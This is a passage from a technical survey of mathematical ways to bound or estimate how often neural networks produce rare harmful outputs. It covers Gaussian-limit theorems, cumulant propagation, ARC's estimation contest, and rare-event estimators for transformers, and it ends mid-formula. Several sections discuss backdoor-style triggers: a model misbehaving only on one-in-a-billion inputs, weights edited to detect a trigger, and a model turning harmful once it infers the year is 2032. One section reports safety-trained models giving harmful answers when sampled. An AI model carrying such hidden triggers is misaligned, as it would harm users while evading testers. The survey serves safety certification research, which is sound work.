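Favaro and colleagues proved that for a random network of width n, any fixed depth and a single input, the total variation distance from the Gaussian limit is at most C/n. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so a better proof could tighten the total variation rule only by a constant factor. Their rate for several inputs is 1/√n. Their rate for the largest error over a region of inputs, with a smooth activation function, is n^(−1/8), which is 0.32 at width 10,000.

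They leave most of the constants unspecified. Celli's explicit bounds, which also allow non-Gaussian weights, shrink at the slower rate of 1/√n. For one hidden layer, the constant includes a factor of 7 · 2²⁰, about seven million, and another of at least 160⁶, about 10¹³. If the remaining factors were 1, the bound would fall below 1 only for widths above 10⁴⁰. Since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, this bound gives no information about probabilities at any practical width. Celli obtains sharper bounds in special cases, such as ReLU with Gaussian weights.

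Several recent theorems use the Wasserstein distance, which pairs random networks with random draws from the limit so that their outputs are as close as possible, then measures the remaining difference. The order-2 version is the root mean square difference, and order p averages the p-th power instead. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves a rate of 1/√n for every order p at a fixed list of inputs, for recurrent networks and attention layers as well as multilayer perceptrons.

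High orders penalise large differences heavily, which is what rare events require. If the order-p distance is c_p/√n, Markov's inequality gives

$$\eta\le\left(\frac{c_p}{\delta\sqrt n}\right)^{p}.$$

With n = 10,000, δ = ½, p = 6 and c₆ = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹¹, small enough for a one-in-a-billion guarantee at a practical width. With c₆ = 10, it is 6 × 10⁻⁵. The usefulness of such a theorem therefore depends on its constants, which Agazzi and colleagues do not calculate. The bound behind the label-flipping certificates, (ln n)/√n with an exponentially small chance of failure, also lacks calculated constants.

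A guarantee about all inputs also depends on the number of inputs compared. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, show that under a condition on the kernel, the total error over N fixed inputs is at most of order √(N/n), which is informative only when the width n exceeds N. They then measure the error per input and take ever finer sets of inputs, which gives a rate of 1/√n for the largest error over any bounded region. The theorem requires one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU. Its constant contains the factor (r + 1)^d, where r is the degree of the polynomial and d is the number of input coordinates. For r = 2 and d = 100, that factor is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

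All of these results concern untrained networks. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) covers trained networks with one hidden layer in the kernel regime. It bounds the squared Wasserstein distance at a single test input by a multiple of (ln n)/n plus a term that grows with training time t like t⁸. The second term comes from rare initialisations for which the proof has no lower limit on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Because this term is divided by a high power of the width, it hardly affects the average unless training is extremely long, but a guarantee about rare events can depend on those initialisations.

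Mosig García and colleagues also trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths up to 256 and found that the distance fell as a power of the width. They calculate that with 10,000 samples, such a measurement becomes unreliable at a width of about 650, where the distance drops below the sampling noise.

The theorem by Glasgow and Bruna covers networks that learn features, and it measures their difference from the infinite-width limit over inputs. It can fail for some draws of the initial neurons, with a probability that shrinks as a power of n.

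| Theorem | Networks | Inputs | Distance | Rate | What is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favaro and colleagues | Untrained, any depth | One | Total variation | 1/n | Weights |
| Favaro and colleagues | Untrained, smooth activation | Every input in a region | Wasserstein, largest error | n^(−1/8) | Weights |
| Celli | Untrained, general weights | One | Kolmogorov (events of the form f > τ) and Wasserstein | 1/√n | Weights |
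| Agazzi and colleagues | Untrained, many architectures | Fixed list | Wasserstein, every order | 1/√n | Weights |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Untrained, polynomial activation | Every input in a region | Wasserstein, largest error | 1/√n | Weights |
| Mosig García and colleagues | Trained, kernel regime | One | Wasserstein | √((ln n)/n) | Initial weights |
| Glasgow and Bruna | Trained, feature learning | Average over inputs | Root mean square | 1/√n at best | Inputs, for nearly every initialisation |

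A harm rate is defined for fixed weights and random inputs, whereas most rows have fixed inputs and random weights. Averaging over networks partly connects the two. Suppose that for every input, at most one random network in a billion gives a harmful output. Then the average harm rate across networks is also at most one in a billion, and by Markov's inequality at most one network in a thousand has a harm rate above one in a million. This would be a respectable guarantee if the theorem covered the developer's training.

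### Large deviations

Far out in the tail, a correction of order 1/n is no longer small. In the ReLU example this happens at around n^(1/4) standard deviations, which is 10 for n = 10,000. Large-deviation theory describes events further out still, where the output is of order √n. It shows that

$$\Pr\big[f/\sqrt n\ge x\big]\approx e^{-nI(x)}$$

for some rate function I. Vogel (2024), in *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation*, proved such a principle for deep ReLU networks at a finite list of inputs. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, filled a gap in that argument and extended the result to the whole function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) treats convolutional networks. The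 randomness in this work is in the weights.

For one input, the rate function has the form

$$I(x)=\min_v\Big\{\frac{x^2}{2v}+I_V(v)\Big\},$$

where v is the output's variance given the last hidden layer, and I_V(v) is the cost of a hidden layer that produces this variance. A large output can come from an unusual hidden layer, an unusual draw of the output weights, or a mixture of the two, and the minimum finds the likeliest mixture.

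In the ReLU example, the Gaussian limit fixes v at ½, which gives I(1) = 1. The real network is more likely to reach x = 1 because its v can rise to 1.34. A hidden layer with that variance contributes 0.15 to I(1) and the draw of output weights another 0.37, so I(1) is 0.52. At n = 100, this is the event that the output exceeds 10, or 14 standard deviations. Its probability is about e⁻⁵², but the Gaussian limit gives about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too low by some twenty orders of magnitude, even though the limit describes typical outputs well.

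A large-deviation principle gives only the leading exponent of a rare event's probability. Multiplying the probability by e^(√n) would not change the rate function, but at n = 10,000 that factor is e¹⁰⁰. The principle alone is therefore a poor source of numerical bounds. Macci and colleagues describe large deviations during training as a largely open problem.

### How many neurons a trigger needs

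Suppose inputs are random lists of 100 numbers, each +1 or −1, and a model should misbehave only when the first 30 are all +1. That happens for one input in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A single neuron with a constant offset can detect this trigger, because those 30 numbers sum to 30 when the trigger is present and to at most 28 otherwise. Suppose also that every neuron's activation lies between 0 and 1, and that no output weight exceeds 10 in size. How many neurons must switch from 0 to 1 to raise the output by 1?

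With the mean-field scaling, each neuron adds at most 10/n to the output, so adding a total of 1 takes at least 1,000 neurons out of 10,000, or 100,000 out of a million, which is 10% at every width. With the kernel scaling, each neuron can add up to 10/√n, so 10 neurons out of 10,000 are enough, or 100 out of a million, and the fraction needed shrinks towards zero as the network widens. Gradient descent in the kernel regime would not build such a group, because it moves each neuron only slightly, but someone who edits the weights could.

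A fixed fraction is easier to rule out. If a mean-field network and its limit had the same proportions of neurons doing each job, apart from 1% of neurons, their outputs would differ by at most 0.2 on every input, including the trigger. Vaintrob and Hänni achieve agreement on every input, but for a network they construct by sampling neurons from the limit rather than by training.

A network can be close to its limit on average and still behave differently on the trigger. If the trigger appears in one input in a billion, a difference of 1 on those inputs adds only 10⁻⁹ to the mean squared difference, while a bound of 1/n allows 10⁻⁴ at width n = 10,000. A network could therefore satisfy a bound like Glasgow and Bruna's even if a tenth of its neurons had learned to detect the trigger.

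One very large weight changes both answers. If output weights have no cap, a single neuron with an output weight of 10,000 changes the output of a mean-field network of width 10,000 by 1. With the kernel scaling, an output weight of 100 is enough. ReLU makes this easier because its activation has no upper limit either, so incoming weights of 100 and an output weight of 100 would have the same effect in the mean-field network.

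Anyone with the weights can check for this by looking for the largest ones. Training with a penalty on squared weights also discourages it. Spreading the effect over all 10,000 neurons of the mean-field network takes output weights of 1, whose squares add up to 10,000, while a single output weight of 10,000 has a square of 100 million. But the penalty doesn't rule out the concentrated solution, so a guarantee needs a cap on the size of the weights.

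### From most inputs to nearly all

Smoothness seems to offer a way from average closeness to closeness everywhere. If two functions differ greatly at one input and neither changes abruptly, they must also differ at nearby inputs, and this shows up in the average. Wiederhold and colleagues state an inequality of this kind. Suppose the difference between the functions changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, over a cube of side 1 in d dimensions. Up to constants, a root mean square difference of s then limits the largest difference to

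$$s^{2/(d+2)}.$$

For s = 0.01, this is 0.05 in one dimension but 0.91 in 100 dimensions, because a tall bump in the function can occupy almost none of the volume in 100 dimensions. Reducing the largest difference to ½ there would require s = 2⁻⁵¹. If s shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, that takes a width of about 5 × 10³⁰.

A one-in-a-billion guarantee allows the network to be far from its limit on a tiny fraction of inputs. With a harm threshold of 0.5, it is enough that the limit scores at most 0.3 on all but half a billionth of inputs, and that the network stays within 0.2 of the limit on all but another half a billionth. Establishing the second condition by sampling would require comparing the network and the limit on about six billion inputs without finding an exception, which is more work than testing the network directly. The condition therefore has to come from a proven bound with explicit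 constants. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) notes that existing theorems about the mean-field limit typically lack such a bound at finite width.

The first condition is a claim about rare events in the limit. The kernel-limit theorem about Layer Norm comes closest to establishing it. If the theorem's bound on the mean prediction were well below the harm threshold, the mean prediction would be too. However, the theorem does not show that any finite network stays close to that limit on every input.

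## Calculating rare-output probabilities from the weights of a random network

Most of the theorems in the previous section describe how the output for a fixed input varies across random networks. A developer has one network and wants to know how its output varies across inputs. Wu and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center, have an algorithm that calculates a network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running the network. The algorithm relies on the network being wide, though it never compares the network with an infinite-width limit. Each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so the sum is nearly Gaussian over inputs, and the algorithm has to correct only small deviations from that.

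### One network, many inputs

The networks are multilayer perceptrons with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each hidden layer. Their weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are lists of n independent standard Gaussians. With a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the average output has an exact formula. Let w_j be the list of weights leading into hidden neuron j, and W_ij the weight from that neuron to output i. Over random inputs, the sum w_j·x is Gaussian with standard deviation |w_j|, and the average ReLU of such a sum is |w_j|/√(2π). Therefore

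$$\mathbb E_x[f_i(x)]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_j W_{ij}\,|w_j|.$$

For a typical wide network of this kind, the formula gives a value about 0.8 above or below zero, depending on the weights. Averaging over the weights gives zero for every input, because each output weight is as likely to be negative as positive. This average is correct for the ensemble, but the developer can't use it to learn about the particular network.

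*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fixes one input to a ReLU network of width n, lets the weights vary, and finds that the fourth cumulant for the outputs of two neurons at depth ℓ is exactly (1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1. This value is the same for a harmless network and a harmful one of the same depth and width. By contrast, the cumulants that Wu and colleagues calculate depend on the individual weights.

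### Cumulant propagation, step by step

With a second hidden layer, the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian over inputs, and the simple formula fails. The Alignment Research Center had proposed a method for such problems in 2022, called cumulant propagation. It describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants over the random inputs. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. Third and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm keeps cumulants up to some order K and works forward through the network:

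1. Start from the input, whose means are 0, whose covariance matrix is the identity and whose higher cumulants are 0.
2. Pass through a layer of weights W. Means μ become Wμ, and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on. This step is exact.
3. Pass through the activation function, using an approximation that keeps only the largest terms.
4. Repeat for each layer, and return the means of the outputs.

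The third step uses Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian variables. Suppose the sums Z_i and Z_j that two neurons receive are jointly Gaussian. The covariance of their activations is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,c_k^{(i)}\,c_k^{(j)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k.$$

For a smooth activation function, the Hermite coefficient c_k^(i) is the average of the function's k-th derivative over the values of Z_i. Two different neurons in a wide random network typically have a covariance of about 1/√n. At n = 10,000, the covariance is about 0.01 and its square is about 0.0001, so the terms of the series soon become negligible. A similar but longer formula gives the third and higher cumulants, which also shrink as the network widens.

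### A network small enough to do by hand

Take K = 2 and a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One hidden neuron receives z₁ = x₁ and the other receives z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Both sums have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.

After the ReLU, each activation has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and variance ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The slope of a ReLU is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so c₁ is ½ for both neurons. The leading term of the series therefore puts the covariance of the activations a₁ and a₂ at ½ × ½ × 0.6 = 0.15. (The exact value is 0.180.)

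A neuron in the next layer that receives a₁ − a₂ has an input with mean 0, and the algorithm gives this input a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If the input were Gaussian, its average after the ReLU would be √0.382/√(2π) = 0.246, which is the K = 2 estimate. With K = 1, the algorithm ignores covariances, so it gets a variance of 0.682 and an estimate of 0.329.

The true average is 0.178. Most of the remaining error comes from the Gaussian assumption, since even the exact covariance would give 0.227. With only two neurons, a₁ − a₂ is exactly zero whenever both sums are negative, which happens on 35% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable would almost never be exactly zero. A sum over hundreds of neurons is much closer to Gaussian.

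### Two repairs

The algorithm described by the four steps doesn't work, because its error stays the same however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues needed two changes to fix this.

The first concerns variances. When the series is applied to a neuron paired with itself, the covariance on the right is the neuron's own variance. Neither this variance nor its powers shrink with width. In the example, the leading term alone would put the variance of each activation at 0.25 instead of 0.341. The repaired algorithm calculates variances directly from the averages of φ and φ². It does the same for every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation function.

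The other change applies when K is odd. With K = 1 the algorithm tracks only means, but the average output of a ReLU also depends on the variance of its input. Wu and colleagues therefore carry one extra number through each layer, the sum of the variances. For K = 3 the extra number is a corresponding sum of fourth-order cumulants.

A wide example shows what goes wrong without these changes. Let each of n hidden neurons respond to its own input, and let the next neuron add up their activations, half with weight 1/√n and half with weight −1/√n. As n grows, its average after the ReLU approaches 0.233. The repaired algorithm gives 0.233 for both K = 1 and K = 2. Without the repairs, K = 2 gives 0.199 at every width, and K = 1, which has to assume a variance of 1, gives 0.399. (In the two-neuron network, the unrepaired K = 2 calculation happens to give exactly the right answer, because its mistake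 about the variances cancels the error from the Gaussian assumption. Widening the network removes the second error and leaves the first.)

Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in random networks with four hidden layers. At large widths, the repaired algorithm's squared error fell in proportion to n^(−K), while the unrepaired version's error levelled off.

### What is proved

The baseline for comparison is sampling, which takes about 1/ε² inputs to estimate an average with a typical error of ε. Each run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, so the total is of order n²/ε² operations per layer.

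Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. The target error ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of n. The first theorem states that the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which only matches sampling. The second requires a target with ε² at most of order 1/n², and reduces the time to

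$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factorised algorithm saves computation by storing the highest-order cumulants in a form that takes n^(K−1) numbers instead of n^K. For a network of width 1,000 and an error of 0.001, sampling takes about 10¹² operations per layer and the factorised algorithm takes about 10⁹, ignoring constants.

Wu and colleagues counted the operations for K up to 4. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers, the factorised algorithm at K = 3 takes 30n³L² + 39n³L operations, plus smaller terms. But the error bound in the theorems contains unspecified constants that depend on the depth and on K, so Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* warns that the theory guarantees nothing about any particular width. The theorems also cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU networks used in most of the experiments. Wu and colleagues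 believe that more work would extend the proofs to general activation functions.

### The cost of depth

How the error grows with depth is a conjecture. For L hidden layers, Wu and colleagues expect the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, to be at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

for some constant c_K that depends only on K. They have a heuristic argument for this, and at width 256 the measured errors grew roughly like L^K. The error of sampling does not grow with depth at all.

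Taking the conjecture at face value, we can work out where the algorithm should win. Sampling would need about (n/L)^K runs to reach the same error, each costing about n²L operations. The factorised algorithm costs about n^K L². Its advantage over sampling is then roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{L^{K+1}},$$

leaving out constants. For n = 256 and K = 4, this is about 2,000 with two hidden layers, 64 with four and 2 with eight.

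Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm on five random ReLU networks in each configuration and used averages over 17 billion samples per network as the true values. At width 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on plain sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Networks with GELU and tanh activations gave similar results to ReLU.

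The algorithm is weaker on narrow networks, where a higher K can make the estimate worse. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations, not running time. In running time, the algorithm still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers but generally did less well, because it spent most of its time on a small share of operations that the researchers had not optimised.

### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues replaced the last layer of ReLUs with a function that returns 1 if a neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability, over random inputs, that the sum exceeds 3. This threshold stands in for the harm detector, although a random network's output isn't actually harmful.

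The test ran the factorised algorithm at K = 3 on networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers below the threshold, using 205 random seeds. The computing budget was equivalent to about 5,695 samples. Sampling on this budget is very inaccurate for probabilities far below one in 5,695. At a hundredth of that, about 1.8 in a million, 99% of trials contain no event, and most of the others give an estimate a hundred times too high. The root mean square error is ten times the true probability, whereas always guessing zero would give an error equal to the probability.

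Cumulant propagation had an error of under 30% at such probabilities. Matching that accuracy by sampling would take about six million samples, over a thousand times the budget.

The third cumulant contributed much of this accuracy. One rival method used samples to estimate only the mean and variance of each final sum and then read the probability off a Gaussian tail. Most of its error came from ignoring the higher cumulants. To see how much they matter, suppose a sum has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and skewness s (its third cumulant in these units). With Q and g as before for the Gaussian tail probability and density, the first correction gives

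$$Q(z)+\frac{s}{6}\,(z^2-1)\,g(z).$$

A skewness of only 0.05 raises the probability of exceeding three standard deviations by 22% and doubles the probability of exceeding five. Another competing method estimated the third cumulant from samples and used it in the same kind of formula. It was more accurate than the Gaussian tail but less accurate than cumulant propagation, which calculates the cumulants from the weights.

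Cumulant propagation outperformed every other method only down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. For rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero. This may be because the correction is already as large as the Gaussian probability at five standard deviations, where the formula gives a slightly negative probability if the skewness is −0.05. A failure rate of one in a billion is below the range where the algorithm was useful in the experiment.

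### An estimate without an upper limit

The algorithm gives an estimate but doesn't bound its error for a particular network. Its theorems bound only the average squared error over random weights, up to unknown constants. They apply to additive error, not relative error, and don't cover the threshold function, which isn't a polynomial. The 30% relative error on rare events is therefore an experimental finding about random networks.

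For safety, the dangerous error is to underestimate the probability of harm, and the algorithm does this on the two-neuron network. Suppose the model does harm when a₁ + a₂ exceeds 5. With K = 2, the algorithm gives this sum a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.982, and so a harm probability of about one in 90,000. But a ReLU's output is never less than its input, so a₁ + a₂ is at least z₁ + z₂. Since z₁ + z₂ is Gaussian with variance 3.2, it exceeds 5 on 0.26% of inputs. The true harm probability is therefore at least 0.26%, more than 200 times the estimate.

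A two-neuron network is an unfair test of a method for wide networks, but training could leave a wide network with a few very large weights that dominate its output. Turning the estimate into a bound would require proving how much the dropped terms could contribute for the network's particular weights.

### Training on calculated averages

The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can use it in place of a loss measured on samples. If harm is so rare that no training example shows it, ordinary training does not penalize it, but a loss calculated from the weights could still account for it.

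Wu and colleagues tried this on a simpler task, distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. To calculate the loss, they treated the two networks as one, with no connections between the halves. They fed both halves the same random input and used K = 2 to estimate the mean squared difference between the outputs.

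The student learned to match the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which used 36 samples per step and a comparable amount of compute. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to average out, whereas a calculated loss has a bias that can push the weights the same way every time. The algorithm is also reliable only for random weights, and training makes the student's weights progressively less random. The experiment shows that training on a calculated loss is possible, but it did not test the safety benefit because it included no rare event.

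### A contest on deeper networks

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer using a fixed amount of computation. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) acknowledge that the published algorithms break down as networks get deeper, but they strongly expect the best possible algorithms not to use sampling at all.

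Behind this expectation is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, according to which some calculation from a network's structure always does at least as well as sampling. (A stronger conjecture, that such a calculation can always do strictly better, has since failed: Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found.)

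Phase 1 of the contest used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. For K = 3, the rough formula n²/L^(K+1) puts the advantage of cumulant propagation over sampling at 1/16, which is below 1, so sampling should win. As predicted, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026), one of the contestants, investigated why cumulant propagation fails at this depth. Henry ran the Alignment Research Center's K = 2 code on 40 contest networks and found a mean squared error about 39 times that of a sampling method. A single step of the algorithm was accurate. Given the correct means and covariances of the layer below, it predicted the last layer's averages with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁶. Over 32 layers the error grew about fiftyfold.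 Correcting only the covariances at every layer made the final answer worse, because errors in the covariances had partly cancelled errors in the means. Henry then fitted corrections to the errors from running the algorithm through all the layers, which reduced the final error about eightfold. These corrections need 4,096 sampled inputs per network, and the result was still less accurate than sampling.

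The strongest entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, chosen by algebra to spread evenly in all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports an error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for one such entry, against 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for random inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by the same contestant as the study of depth 32, describes a proof that uses the infinite-width covariance of random 32-layer networks. It shows that no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs, combined with non-negative weights, can do more than about 0.02% better than the algebraic one. This result concerns the ensemble of random networks, which suits the task of choosing inputs before seeing the network.

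Cumulant methods also improved during the contest. One entry described in the census compresses the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. Its last-layer error was 77% lower than that of the factorised K = 3 algorithm, but still 7.9 times that of the algebraic set of inputs. The team behind it found that error grows with depth to the power of 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4. In a separate entry, the team used a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers to correct an average over sampled inputs, which reduced the error by about 18%.

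For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. The rough formula gives it a 16-fold advantage at K = 3, but omits constants that could easily cancel that advantage. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd has promised a report with the final ranking and a classification of the methods, but as of early December no final results appear to be public.

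## Extending such estimates to trained models

Cumulant propagation relies on random weights, but deployed networks are trained. For trained language models, researchers have so far estimated the probabilities of rare outputs without using width. They run the model a limited number of times and choose or recombine the runs so that rare outputs turn up more often. These methods work on real transformers, but they don't give an upper bound on the probability of harm.

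### Estimates on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The prompts were random strings of tokens, drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. As a stand-in for harm, they used the event that the model scored one chosen token highest as the next token. They ran each model on 2³² prompts, about four billion, to get reference probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With plain sampling, the chosen token would usually never score highest in that many runs.

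Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a different distribution q, under which the target token t is more common, and weight each hit to compensate:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{M(x)=t\}\right].$$

If a prompt is 10,000 times as common under q as under D, a hit on it counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. The simpler method builds q by increasing the probability of each prompt token separately, using gradients to find which tokens raise the target's score. The other method takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The simpler method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

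The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts. Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final hidden activations on n prompts and splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token. It combines every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial activations from n runs. With 65,536 runs that is over four billion, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The last method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

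Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. The Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. (Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not have.)

They needed the rescaling because of how they scored the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their loss is

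$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a follow-up from July 2026, replaces this loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

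The follow-up also introduces an estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of common ones. If half the samples pass each stage, 30 stages reach a probability of about one in a billion. At each stage the algorithm discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the others and randomly perturbs the copies. It draws the activations from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to real ones, so some may not correspond to any possible prompt.

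On the same benchmark, the new estimator beat the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model when the loss penalized over- and underestimates about equally. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition won because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, so an estimate was typically off by a factor of about 4 at the low end and over 1,000 at the high end.

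Even the reference values are imprecise at such low probabilities. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of nearly 50%. The follow-up describes its estimator as a diagnostic, not a method of certification.

### Harmful answers from larger models

In April 2026 Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt when its answers vary. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests that made no attempt to trick the model, and another model judged the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

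To reduce the number of samples needed, they used importance sampling again. They shifted the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, drew answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write the same text. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but required only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

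Harmless-looking changes to a prompt could greatly raise the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which 10,000 plain samples are too few to check. The worst of 25 rewordings, none designed as an attack, raised it to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among unseen requests from estimates on a random 30% of the collection. But both groups came from the same set of rewordings, so the test provides little evidence about prompts of a different kind.

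Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can easily be too low. Suppose a model's true harm probability is 10⁻⁴, and nine tenths of it comes from a kind of answer that the unsafe version gives only once in a million tries. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain no answers of that kind and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵. About one run in a thousand will contain one and give an estimate of about 0.09, which raises the average across runs to 10⁻⁴.

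One twentieth of such an estimate is a lower bound on the true probability with 95% confidence. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. A matching upper bound would require showing that the unsafe version produces every kind of harmful answer often enough.

### When nobody can find the trigger

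Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, acknowledges that searching for bad inputs currently works better on transformers than analyzing the weights. The argument for analyzing the weights is that search can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a particular output, but anyone who knows what the model computes can estimate that output's probability as about one divided by the number of possible outputs.

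Hilton's other example is a model that behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. Testers might write fake newspaper articles from that year but fail to make them convincing, because they don't know who will be president. They could instead randomise the details they can't predict. An estimator might then identify three neurons that each check one detail and that cause the harmful behaviour if all three fire. It could estimate how often that happens even if no one has found an article that activates all three.

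An estimator of this kind has to work on trained weights, and Hilton expects that to be much harder than the random case.

### What training does to the cumulants

Cumulant propagation drops the higher-order cumulants, which are small in a wide random network. The Alignment Research Center explains that particular higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network. Training can create exact relationships among many neurons, and these may not appear in the means and covariances at all.

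Suppose training has produced ten neurons whose values are independent random signs, +1 or −1, over the inputs. The next layer has 45 neurons, one for each pair of these ten, and each returns +1 if its two signs agree and −1 if they differ. The model does harm when the sum of these 45 values exceeds 40.

Each value has mean 0 and variance 1, and any two are uncorrelated. An estimate that uses only means and covariances treats the sum as a Gaussian with variance 45. The threshold is six standard deviations away under this Gaussian, so the estimated harm probability is about 1.2 in a billion. But all 45 pairs agree whenever the ten original signs are equal, which happens on one input in 512, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than a million.

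Adding the third cumulant improves the estimate only a little. If signs 1 and 2 agree and signs 2 and 3 agree, then signs 1 and 3 must agree too, so some triples of neurons have a third-order cumulant of 1. In a wide random network, this cumulant would be close to 0. Including these triples in the tail formula from the previous section raises the estimate to about one in ten million, which is still nearly 20,000 times too low.

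Tracking every cumulant to a high enough order is impractical. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 10¹⁶ entries in its table of fourth-order cumulants, before allowing for symmetry. However, someone who knows that the 45 neurons compare ten signs can get the exact answer with a one-line calculation. The Alignment Research Center proposes giving the estimator this kind of knowledge, which it calls advice.

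### Structure plus randomness

Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, and a random part. The estimator would follow the structured part closely and handle the random part with the methods that work for random networks. They borrow the idea from the dichotomy between structure and randomness in mathematics, and leave the details to future work.

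A simple case shows how this could work. One gradient step on a single example changes a hidden weight matrix by

$$-\eta\,g\,a^{\top},$$

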